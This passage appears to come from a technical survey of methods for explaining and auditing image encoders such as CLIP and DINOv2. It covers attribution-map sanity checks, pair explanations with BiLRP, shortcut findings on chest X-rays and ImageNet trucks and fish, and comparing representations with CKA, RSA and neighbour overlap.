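A shortcut for making an attribution map from a vision transformer is to treat each patch embedding as if it represented the whole image. With CLIP, this means computing the cosine similarity between each patch embedding and the embedding of a caption such as "a photo of an elephant". *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, October 2026) tested whether patches on the object score higher than those in the background.

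The answer depended heavily on the model. Object patches had the higher average in 94.4% of images for the base-size DINOv2 with its classifier, but in only 63.5% for the large version. For one of the standard CLIP models, the figure was 2.0%, so background patches nearly always had the higher average. All the image-text models tested showed this inversion to some degree, as did some accurate classifiers.

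Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a model's output doesn't determine which pattern appears. They built a small transformer with a constant that can be changed without affecting the output for any image. Positive values of the constant make the object's patches score higher on average, values of −1 or below make them score lower, and very large values in either direction make the difference vanish.

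An inverted map therefore doesn't show that a model relies on the background. RELAX avoids this particular ambiguity because it uses only inputs and outputs, so it would give the same map for the small transformer's output at every allowed value of the constant. Schaffer and colleagues did not test gradient-based maps, so their result doesn't discredit those methods.

### Randomising the weights

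If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on a classifier in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights starting with the layer nearest the output and working down, and compared the maps at each stage.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, as their maps changed when the model's layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients, gave nearly the same map even with every layer randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

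In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, although the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image's own structure appears in the map whatever the gradients are. Someone judging by eye could easily miss that the positive and negative scores had changed places.

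Overlap tests can miss this kind of failure. In Wickstrøm and colleagues' pointing game, Guided Backpropagation scored 66.6% and plain gradients 67.1% on PASCAL VOC for the supervised encoder.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that coarse maps look more alike before and after randomisation simply because of their low resolution. RELAX's masks are also coarse, so some similarity is to be expected. The correlation between maps of unrelated images can serve as a baseline for judging it.

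*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the task and data. Its tests used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave different maps for an untrained network. So a method that fails the original test is suspect but may still be useful for some tasks.

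Passing proves even less. A map of random numbers generated from the model's weights would change completely with new weights, yet explain nothing.

Adebayo and colleagues' second test, training on shuffled labels, has no direct equivalent for a self-supervised encoder because there are no labels to shuffle. Randomising the weights needs no adaptation. The auditor computes the same similarity target with the untrained encoder and also uses that encoder to produce the reference embeddings.

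### What people prefer

Wickstrøm and colleagues asked 13 people to choose the best of six maps for each of ten images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, and its filtered version, U-RELAX, received 29. The three gradient methods together received 21, and a random map received one. Some participants said they preferred maps that covered objects to those that traced edges. For some images, they disagreed with most of the maps and would have drawn a different one.

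Participants clearly preferred RELAX, but they could only judge whether a map matched their own idea of what matters in a photograph, because they had no way to know what the encoder used. Such a study helps in choosing between maps that have already passed other tests, since a map is of little use if people can't read it.

### Should different outputs give different maps?

Arrighi and colleagues also gave a better score to maps that changed when the user asked about another class. An experiment by Crabbé and van der Schaar shows how this criterion can fail.

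The experiment used variational autoencoders designed to be disentangled, so that each coordinate of the embedding tracks one property of the image, such as a shape's position or size. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly training encourages this. The experiment included 120 models for each dataset, 20 for each combination of two designs and three values of $\beta$. Each coordinate had its own attribution map, and the
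test measured the correlation between these maps.

If separate properties came from separate pixels, a higher $\beta$ should make the maps less alike. On MNIST, the rank correlation between $\beta$ and map similarity was −0.15, a slight effect in the expected direction. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, it was +0.43, so the maps became more alike as $\beta$ increased.

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that a shape's edges show both its position and its size. Two coordinates can therefore track different properties using the same pixels, and correct maps for them will then overlap. The maps were also erratic. One coordinate responded to the inside of a square in one image but only to the edges in a similar image, so errors in the maps may have contributed to the overlap. Either way, similar maps are not evidence that two coordinates carry the same information.

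### A minimum set of tests

An auditor can run the following tests on a modest sample of images. The fourth adapts the two-object idea to encoders. The auditor joins a dog photograph and a car photograph, uses photographs of other dogs as the corpus and of other cars as the foil, and checks that the dog half scores higher than the car half.

| Test | Compare with | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
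| Recompute the map with new masks or more steps | The first map | Too much sampling or numerical error |
| Randomise the weights | Maps of unrelated images | The map mostly reflects the image or the network's design |
| Remove the top pixels and measure the similarity target | Random and centre-first removal, with two kinds of fill | The ranking is poor, or the encoder handles the fill unpredictably |
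| Explain a two-photograph collage | The half that should score higher | The map is wrong, or the encoder does not separate the two subjects |
| Remove the top pixels and measure a labelled classifier or the system in use | Random and centre-first removal | The similarity has little to do with that task |

If no removal order changes the target much, the third test gives no evidence for or against the map. Before the collage test, the auditor should check that the encoder separates ordinary photographs of dogs and cars, which helps to distinguish the two causes of failure. For relevance propagation, the auditor should also check that the scores add up to a reasonable fraction of the target, because none of these tests would reliably detect a map that sums to zero.

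A map that passes the first four tests but fails the last may still correctly explain the similarity score. The auditor should then choose a different target, such as the output of the system in use, because a better attribution method would not help.

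## Explaining why a model treats two inputs as alike

The attribution maps described so far score the parts of one input while the reference stays fixed. When an encoder places two chest X-rays close together, such a map can highlight a region in one without showing what it matches in the other. To find out why the encoder treats the two as alike, an auditor needs a score for each pair of regions, one from each image.

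### Why the scores belong to pairs

The simplest case is a linear encoder. It has a fixed vector $w_i$ for each feature $i$ and adds these vectors up, each multiplied by the amount $x_i$ of that feature in the input, so $f(x)=\sum_i x_i w_i$. Multiplying out the dot product of two embeddings gives

$$f(x)^\top f(x') = \sum_i \sum_{j} x_i\, x'_{j}\,\big(w_i^\top w_{j}\big) .$$

Each term pairs one feature of the first input with one feature of the second. A pair contributes if both features are present and the encoder gives them related vectors.

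Suppose two photographs each show a dog and a car, with every feature equal to 1. Encoder A has the vector $(1,1)$ for dogs and $(1,-1)$ for cars. Encoder B has $(1,0)$ for both, so its embeddings don't distinguish dogs from cars. Both encoders give each photograph the embedding $(2,0)$, so the similarity is 4 either way.

| First photograph | Second photograph | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
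| Dog | Dog | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | Car | 0 | 1 |
| Car | Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Car | Car | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **4** |

A map of the first photograph alone adds up each part's scores over the whole second photograph, so it gives the dog 2 and the car 2 for both encoders. Only the pair scores show that encoder B matches dogs with cars.

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, conclude that attribution to single features is not enough for similarity models. This is right when the user wants to know which features of one input matched which features of the other, but too strong when the user only wants to know which parts of a photograph keep it near a fixed reference.

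### BiLRP

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended this decomposition to deep networks with a method called BiLRP. It applies layer-wise relevance propagation to each coordinate of the embedding, which gives one map per coordinate for each image. It then multiplies every score in the first image's map by every score in the second's, and adds the resulting tables over all coordinates:

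$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_{m} \mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x)\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x') .$$

In encoder A, the first coordinate's map gives the dog 1 and the car 1, so all four products are 1. The second coordinate's map gives the dog 1 and the car −1, so the product is 1 for matching parts and −1 for mismatched parts. Adding the two tables of products gives 2 for matching parts and 0 for mismatched parts, as before.

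The sum doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes. With gradient-based maps, rotating the embedding leaves it unchanged, just as it does the dot product.

BiLRP needs a backward pass for every coordinate of both embeddings, which comes to 8,192 passes for one pair of DINOv3 embeddings. Eberle and colleagues reduced the number of passes by projecting the network's output onto 100 random directions, which approximately preserves dot products. They proved that, for networks with rectified linear units and no bias terms, the pair scores add up to the similarity. Most networks have bias terms, so a user should compare the total with the actual similarity.

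To test BiLRP against known answers, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. The correct explanation links the matching digits and nothing else. BiLRP came closer to it than three simpler methods, one of which didn't distinguish matching digits from the others. The result depended on $\gamma$, the setting that gives positive weights extra influence. The best value was about 0.09. For photographs, where no correct answer was available, the team used values up to 0.5.

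They also explained why VGG-16, an older network trained with labels, treated certain photographs as similar. It matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head, and in another pair the similarity came from a small white calf rather than the two large animals. The network also gave nearby frames of a sports video similar embeddings. For a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizeable part of the similarity came from the stationary corner flag, so similar embeddings don't necessarily mean that the network recognises an athlete in motion.

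### Matching images with captions

CLIP has separate encoders for images and captions. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, adapted Integrated Gradients to such models. Let $g$ be the image encoder, $h$ the caption encoder, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ two uninformative references, here a black image and a caption of padding tokens. The method explains

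$$\big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)^\top\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big),$$

the dot product of the changes from reference to input. Integrated Gradients divides each coordinate of these changes among the parts of the image or the caption. Multiplying the two divisions and adding over coordinates gives the score of image part $i$ and caption part $j$:

$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i \Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j .$$

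Here $J^a_{ki}$ is the gradient of coordinate $k$ with respect to image part $i$, averaged along the path from the black image to the real one, and $J^b_{kj}$ is its counterpart for the caption. The matrices $J^a$ and $J^b$ are called integrated Jacobians.

The scores add up to the similarity itself only if the references have almost no similarity to anything. Suppose an image and caption have a similarity of 0.30, the black image and the caption 0.18, the image and the empty caption 0.20, and the two references 0.19. The scores then add up to $0.30-0.18-0.20+0.19=0.11$ instead of 0.30. An auditor can measure this gap by embedding the two references. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* removes the gap by moving the references to zero, but this lowered the best sentence encoder's correlation with human similarity ratings from 87.6 to 85.9.

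Moeller and colleagues used the pointing game to check whether the highest-scoring patch for a single word, such as "dog", fell on the object it named. For OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, their method scored 79.0% and the best alternative 54.6%. They also tested images with two different objects, both mentioned in the caption. The score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A map that only favoured the centre of the image could not produce this difference, because it would score an object the same way for either word.

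The negative scores are less certain. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) used the method to predict where people look while listening to a sentence. They set all negative scores to zero because researchers generally consider them unreliable, and this worked better than the alternatives they tried.

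Moeller and colleagues also attributed the similarity to a late layer of each encoder, not to the pixels. At that layer, each patch's representation includes information from other patches, so a high score at the dog's position may partly reflect its surroundings. About half of the worst failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, whose objects usually appear together.

### Hiding parts instead of tracing gradients

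*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) describes a method that needs only embeddings. It makes 1,000 randomly masked copies of one input and ranks them by cosine distance to a fixed reference. It then adds up the masks of the closest 10% and subtracts those of the farthest 10%. RELAX weights every mask by its similarity, but Meijer and Bos found that the distances often differed by less than 0.0001, which made such weights nearly equal.

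When a photograph of a bee was compared with one of a fly, the map showed that the wings increased their similarity and the bee's stripes reduced it. That test used class probabilities from a supervised network as embeddings. Another test used CLIP to compare a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". The map highlighted the wheels when the masks left at most a tenth of the image visible, but the body of the car when they left more than a fifth visible. Both maps may be correct, since wheels alone can suggest a bicycle, but a user who tried only one setting would see only one of them.

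Distance Explainer masks only one input, so it produces a map of that input rather than pair scores. It could not distinguish the two encoders in the table above. Hiding the dog in the first photograph lowers the similarity from 4 to 2 for both encoders. Also hiding the car in the second photograph lowers it to 0 for encoder A and 1 for encoder B.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik et al., 2025) masks both inputs in this way and fits a model with a term for every pair. CLIP's encoders run separately, so 100 masked images and 100 masked captions require only 200 encodings to yield 10,000 similarities. Even so, 196 image patches and 30 words form 25,425 pairs, each with its own term. One of the paper's shortcuts is to keep only the 72 patches and words with the largest individual scores, which could drop one whose positive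 and negative matches cancel out. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) offers a more general method, which recomputes any single-input map with other parts hidden and records how much each part's score changes.

### Printed text on chest X-rays

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed use of pair explanations to audit encoders in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. The name now refers to a model that gets the right answer from a shortcut.

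The first case in the preprint is PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues merged two collections to imitate the early pandemic, when few COVID-19 images were available. A hospital dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 pre-pandemic images, all negative. A GitHub collection gathered from many sources supplied 342 positive and 193 negative images.

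BiLRP showed that the encoder correctly treated COVID-positive images as similar, but largely because of text printed on them rather than the disease.

A linear classifier trained on the embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images. The two sources differed sharply:

| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
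| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH | 100% (negatives only) | 0% |

Kauffmann and colleagues trace the errors to the annotations on the images. Most negative training images came from the NIH and had similar annotations in the upper right corner. Negative images from GitHub lacked these annotations, so the classifier often classified them as positive. Maps of the classifier's decisions, averaged over each group of images, also highlighted the annotations.

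The 40% rate comes from only 25 images, ten of which the classifier got wrong. The 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 59%, so the problem is real but its size is uncertain.

The design also makes it hard to attribute the errors to the printed text specifically. Every NIH image was negative, while 62% of the GitHub training images were positive. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the source from any cue, including the signatures that hospitals and scanners leave in an image. This would work with any encoder that represents such cues. One could test the text's role directly by covering it, or copying it onto other X-rays, and measuring the error rate again. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) recounts the reverse test, in which covering the lungs did not affect the performance of certain COVID-19 classifiers, so those classifiers must have used something else.

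### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues directly tested general-purpose encoders by comparing CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins with a supervised network of the same architecture. Barlow Twins resembles SimCLR but uses a different mechanism to prevent identical embeddings. The first task was to classify eight kinds of truck in ImageNet.

BiLRP linked a logo in the lower left corner of two garbage truck photographs when applied to CLIP, but linked the trucks themselves when applied to SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The team then added a similar logo to all 400 test images, so that it no longer indicated a garbage truck. CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while none of the other three models lost more than 0.6 points. Of CLIP's errors on these images, 55.1% were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. This is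 strong evidence for BiLRP's explanation, because it predicted which model would fail and in which direction.

The second task was to classify 16 kinds of fish. People often pose with certain species, such as coho salmon and tench. BiLRP showed that all three encoders based similarity on the people and hardly responded to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues kept only test images with a person in them and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer predicted the species. The supplement also gives accuracies for images without people.

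| Encoder | All fish images | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Supervised | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Reweighting must explain part of SimCLR's drop from 82.2% to 78.6%, which the preprint attributes to the shortcut. Every model was more accurate on all images than on either subset, which is impossible if the overall accuracy is an ordinary average of the two. SimCLR was also no better on images without people. Comparing the last two columns is a fairer test. Barlow Twins was 5.5 points worse when people were present, while the supervised network was 2.3 points better.

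SimCLR may still use the shortcut. On images with people, more than 70% of both SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors were assignments to the six species that people most often appear with, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. However, the evidence from accuracy is convincing only for Barlow Twins.

### Where the shortcuts come from

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts less to the data than to the training methods, which amplify some features and suppress others. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle of the frame tends to appear in both crops and is enough to match them, so training does little to make the encoder represent the fish. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and printed words and faces help it do so. A logo near the edge of a photograph is useful to CLIP but is often missing from one of SimCLR's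 crops.

This fits the results, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the training method. CLIP learned from image–caption pairs collected on the internet, so it differs from SimCLR in its training data as well as its objective. The supervised network had an advantage on fish because its training labels included the species. A cleaner test would train encoders on the same images with different objectives, or change only the cropping.

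If the cause lies in the encoder, fixing the encoder could help every system built on it. In an early layer of CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text.

| Feature maps removed | Original trucks | Logo on every truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

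Removing five maps nearly eliminated the effect of the logo without reducing ordinary accuracy. Removing 20 also made the logo irrelevant, but it removed useful information from the encoder too. The recovery supports the diagnosis, since removing the features that respond to text fixed the errors that text had caused. The team tested this repair only on trucks, so it may not help PubMedCLIP with X-rays. It could also harm a system that must read signs or labels.

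### What a few chosen pairs can miss

A pair explanation can suggest a shortcut nobody had thought to look for, without labels or records of where the images came from. Changing the suspected feature then shows whether a downstream system depends on it. The truck and X-ray audits both explain pairs, but only the truck audit includes this test.

Like the coordinates of a cosine, a strong link explains little if it appears in every pair. If printed text adds equally to the similarity of every pair of X-rays in a collection, it will stand out in the explanation of two COVID-positive images without making them more similar to each other than to the negatives. An auditor can check this by also explaining positive–negative pairs and comparing the scores on the text.

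Kauffmann and colleagues illustrate the X-ray finding in the main paper with two of the 58,311 possible pairs of positive images. Eberle and colleagues used one pair of historical astronomical tables to show that VGG-16 relied partly on the tables' borders, and they argue that a single pair can be enough to validate a similarity model. One pair can reveal a fault, but it can't show how common the fault is or that the model has no others. If a shortcut drives the similarity of 5% of pairs, a random sample of ten pairs has a 60% chance of including none of them, and it takes 59 pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. These probabilities don't apply to pairs picked by hand, because people tend to pick images that look interesting or confirm what they already suspect.

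The drawings can mislead too, since they usually show only the strongest links. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, the top 5% of word pairs accounted for 77% of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative scores often cancelled. Reducing that deviation below 5 points required including at least 78% of the pairs. It helps to report what share of the total similarity the visible links represent.

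Some shortcuts are not tied to any particular region of an image, so explanations that link regions across two images can miss them. Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a detector of manufacturing defects that compares images pixel by pixel with normal examples. Maps of its scores mostly highlighted the real defects, with a faint contribution from the background. The team found that the detector relied on fine noise across the whole image only after they divided the scores by spatial frequency. When a better resizing method removed that noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Similarly, if an encoder groups X-rays by overall contrast or grain, its pair explanations could show no suspicious links.

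## Comparing whole representations with RSA, CKA and shared neighbours

Explaining a few pairs of inputs covers only a few of the relations in a representation. To compare whole representations, an auditor can run two encoders on the same few thousand inputs and measure how closely the similarities between inputs under one encoder match those under the other. This needs no labels, and the embeddings can have different numbers of dimensions.

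Suppose a hospital replaces the encoder behind an audited system with a newer version. If the two versions agree closely, earlier findings about which X-rays the encoder groups together probably still hold. If they don't, the auditor should repeat the work. A developer who wants to combine two encoders would instead look for a pair that disagrees, because they may contribute different information. Neither result shows which encoder is better, and high agreement alone isn't reassuring, because both encoders may group X-rays by hospital.

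### Three ways to score agreement

A model's Gram matrix is the table of dot products between the embeddings of every pair of inputs, $K_{ij} = f(x_i)^\top f(x_j)$. For $n$ inputs, the table is $n \times n$ regardless of the embeddings' length, so we can compare two models' tables entry by entry.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this comparison. In its linear form, the user subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, computes the two centred Gram matrices $\bar K^A$ and $\bar K^B$, and takes the cosine similarity between them as if each were one long vector:

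$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K^A_{ij}\,\bar K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\bar K^A_{ij})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\bar K^B_{ij})^2}} .$$

The score runs from 0 to 1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, uses distances instead. The user computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists of $n(n-1)/2$ distances, usually by rank. The result runs from −1 to 1. Euclidean distances follow from the Gram matrix, since

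$$d_{ij}^2 = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij} ,$$

so RSA on these distances uses no information that the Gram matrix lacks, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out.

Neighbour overlap looks only at each input's closest neighbours. If $\mathcal N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in model A, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{|\mathcal N_k^A(i)\cap \mathcal N_k^B(i)|}{k} .$$

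*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) made this measure popular. Its researchers had first tried CKA, but they found only a very weak trend towards agreement between models and considered CKA's definition of agreement too strict for their purpose.

### An example by hand

Three inputs, P, Q and R, have one-number embeddings. Model A places them at −1, 0 and 1, and model B at −1, −1 and 2. Both sets already average zero, so the centred Gram matrices are

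$$\bar K^A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar K^B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-2\\1&1&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives $1+2+2+4=9$. The squared entries add up to 4 for A and 36 for B, so the lengths are 2 and 6, and CKA is $9/(2\times 6)=0.75$.

For RSA, the distances are:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 0 |
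| P and R | 2 | 3 |
| Q and R | 1 | 3 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.5, with either the raw distances or their ranks.

CKA is higher mainly because of R, which lies far from the average in model B. R's dot product with itself contributes 4 of the numerator's total of 9. RSA gets no such contribution, because the distance from an input to itself is always zero. RSA is also sensitive to the difference in how the models place Q and R, which are one of the closest pairs in model A and one of the most distant in model B.

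In this example, neighbour overlap with $k=1$ depends on how ties are broken. Q is equally far from P and R in model A, and R is equally far from P and Q in model B. Choosing the earlier letter gives a score of 2/3, but other choices give scores from 1/3 to 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore includes a fixed tie-breaking rule in its definition. Exact ties are rare in real embeddings.

The scores of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5 describe the same two models, but they have no common unit and can't be compared with one another. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared the way speech models arrange vowels with the vowels' known acoustic arrangement. Untrained networks typically scored 0.50 with RSA and 0.67 with CKA. In that setting, a CKA score of 0.67 is no better than an untrained network's, while an RSA score of 0.67 is a third of the way from an untrained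 network's score to a perfect match. These baseline scores also depend on the data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for random numbers when the embeddings have many more dimensions than there are inputs.

### What each measure ignores

Two models can differ in ways that leave a score unchanged. In this table, RSA uses Euclidean distances and ranks.

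| Change to one model | CKA | RSA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the embedding space | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply every embedding by the same positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Add the same vector to every embedding | Same | Same | Same |
| Change distances but keep their order | Can change | Same | Same |
| Stretch one axis | Can change | Can change | Can change |

As an example of the fourth row, we can move Q off the line in model A until the three inputs form a triangle with the right angle at Q. The distances change from 1, 2 and 1 to 1.41, 2 and 1.41, so their order stays the same. RSA between the old and new arrangements is 1, but CKA is 0.95.

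RSA's behaviour also depends on which distance it uses. Murphy and colleagues describe RSA as sensitive to rotation. This is true with correlation distance, which depends on the axes, as does the rank measure used earlier to check cosine similarity. Rotation doesn't change cosine distance, but adding the same vector to every embedding does.

None of the measures is invariant to stretching one axis, even though a linear classifier could undo the stretch. If one model places four inputs at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a second model multiplies the second coordinate by ten, CKA between the two models is only 0.71.

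Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately. Older methods such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignore every invertible linear change, including stretches. They proved that any such measure gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. DINOv3 represents each image with 4,096 numbers, so using such a measure to compare its representations on 4,000 images would be meaningless. They also argued that the scale of a direction carries information, because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar directions of largest variance.

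CKA weights the match between two directions by the product of their variances. If a shared direction has ten times the standard deviation of an ordinary one in both models, its variance is a hundred times larger in each, so the match counts 10,000 times as much. When a few dimensions dominate an embedding, CKA therefore mostly compares those. A low score may also reflect a difference in scaling that the training objective never determined, as in the stretched recommender models described earlier.

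### Choosing the inputs, layer, distance and measure

The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much better pre-trained speech models match the acoustic arrangement of vowels than simple sound features do. In English, with 28 vowel categories, the advantage was 0.0545 on the RSA scale. When they drew five categories at random, the advantages from two draws differed by 0.146 on average, more than twice the advantage with 28. Using more categories had no measurable effect on the average advantage but made the results more stable. The rankings of all 27 representations from two random draws correlated at 0.54 with five categories and 0.93 with fourteen.

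Each of their categories averages many recordings, whereas an image comparison usually treats every image separately, so these numbers don't apply directly to images. An auditor should therefore use inputs from the setting in question and report how they were selected. If a sample mixes chest X-rays with dog photographs, almost any two encoders will separate the two kinds, and this similarity can hide differences in how they represent the X-rays. The auditor should also avoid merging groups for convenience. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 categories into 12, every score rose on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03.

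The natural layer to compare is the one that the later system uses. Agreement at one layer is weak evidence of agreement at others. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but less similar later ones. They proposed testing similarity measures by checking whether each layer's most similar layer in a retrained copy of the network was the one at the same position. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time in a ten-layer convolutional network, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the CCA methods. This advantage largely disappeared on transformers, where every method did reasonably well. Searching for the best layer gives deeper models more chances to score highly, so the scores need to be corrected for this.

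The distance, like an explanation target, should match how the later system uses the embeddings. CKA suits comparisons of broad layout, RSA suits cases where only the order of distances is meaningful, and neighbour overlap suits search and nearest-neighbour classification. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly prefers CKA for comparisons across architectures and neighbour measures for local structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that a rise in one score doesn't mean that models have become more alike in every respect.

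Users of neighbour overlap should report $k$ and the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score approaches 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the sample. On 1,024 image–text pairs, better language models agreed more with vision models, but the paper found that this trend weakened on larger samples.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion about how similar models are. Flannery, DeSilvio and colleagues (2025) compared five pathology encoders in *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization*, using 50,000 image tiles from each of three cancers. CKA ranged from 0.46 to 0.95, and neighbour agreement from 0.11 to 0.28. They concluded that the models agree substantially overall but less about local neighbourhoods.

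The two ranges alone don't support that conclusion, because they are on different scales. The neighbour score was also a Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. If two lists of ten have four entries in common, the Jaccard index is $4/16=0.25$, while the overlap score defined above is 0.4.

The order of the models is more informative. In all three cancers, Virchow2 was the model least like the others by CKA, but CONCH was the least similar by neighbour score, so a developer adding the most distinctive model to an ensemble would choose differently depending on the measure. The measures also ranked pairs of models differently. For kidney tissue, the pair MUSK and CONCH had a higher CKA than the pair Virchow2 and H-Optimus (0.88 against 0.76) but a much lower neighbour score (0.12 against 0.23).

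### Six pathology models compared with RSA

Mishra and Lotter (2025) compared six models in this way in *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Three of them, UNI2, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath, learned from tissue images alone by self-distillation. The other three, CONCH, PLIP and KEEP, learned to match images with text. The baseline was a DINOv2 model trained on ordinary photographs.

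The images came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that none of the six models had been trained on. Mishra and Lotter took 250 slides for each of four cancers (one breast, two lung and one colon), cut 50 small patches from each slide, and divided the 50,000 patches into five batches of 10,000. For each model, they computed the Euclidean distance between every pair of patches in a batch, about 50 million distances per batch, and then measured the rank correlation between the models' distances.

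They also used Cliff's delta to measure how strongly the distances depended on slide and disease. For slides, this is the probability that two patches from the same slide are closer than two patches from different slides, minus the probability of the reverse. A value of 0 means no dependence, and 1 means that same-slide pairs are always closer. For disease, they left out pairs from the same slide.

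| Model | Mean RSA with the other five, Euclidean | Mean RSA, correlation distance | Slide dependence | Disease dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2 | 0.421 | 0.527 | 0.751 | 0.144 |
| Virchow2 | 0.419 | 0.383 | 0.615 | 0.120 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.523 | 0.578 | 0.762 | 0.138 |
| CONCH | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.596 | 0.135 |
| PLIP | 0.448 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.152 |
| KEEP | 0.457 | 0.472 | 0.703 | 0.210 |
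| DINOv2 baseline | – | – | 0.367 | 0.066 |

The closest pair was UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, at 0.555. Both were trained with the DINOv2 algorithm. Virchow2 was too, yet it agreed less with UNI2 than with any other pathology model. CONCH and KEEP both agreed most with Prov-GigaPath, although they were trained with text and Prov-GigaPath was not. The training method therefore doesn't predict agreement. The baseline scored 0.503 with PLIP and below 0.3 with every other model. Mishra and Lotter suggest that PLIP stayed closer to ordinary image features because it was trained on only about 208,000 pathology images.

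They describe UNI2 and Virchow2 as the most distinct models and call the findings robust to the choice of distance. This holds for Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath, but UNI2 moves from second-lowest to second-highest agreement with correlation distance. Changing the sample had far less effect. With half as many slides and twice as many patches from each, the agreement scores correlated at 0.997 with the originals.

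It is hard to judge whether 0.555 is high, because the study has no second training run of any model. The score between two runs of UNI2 would be a useful ceiling.

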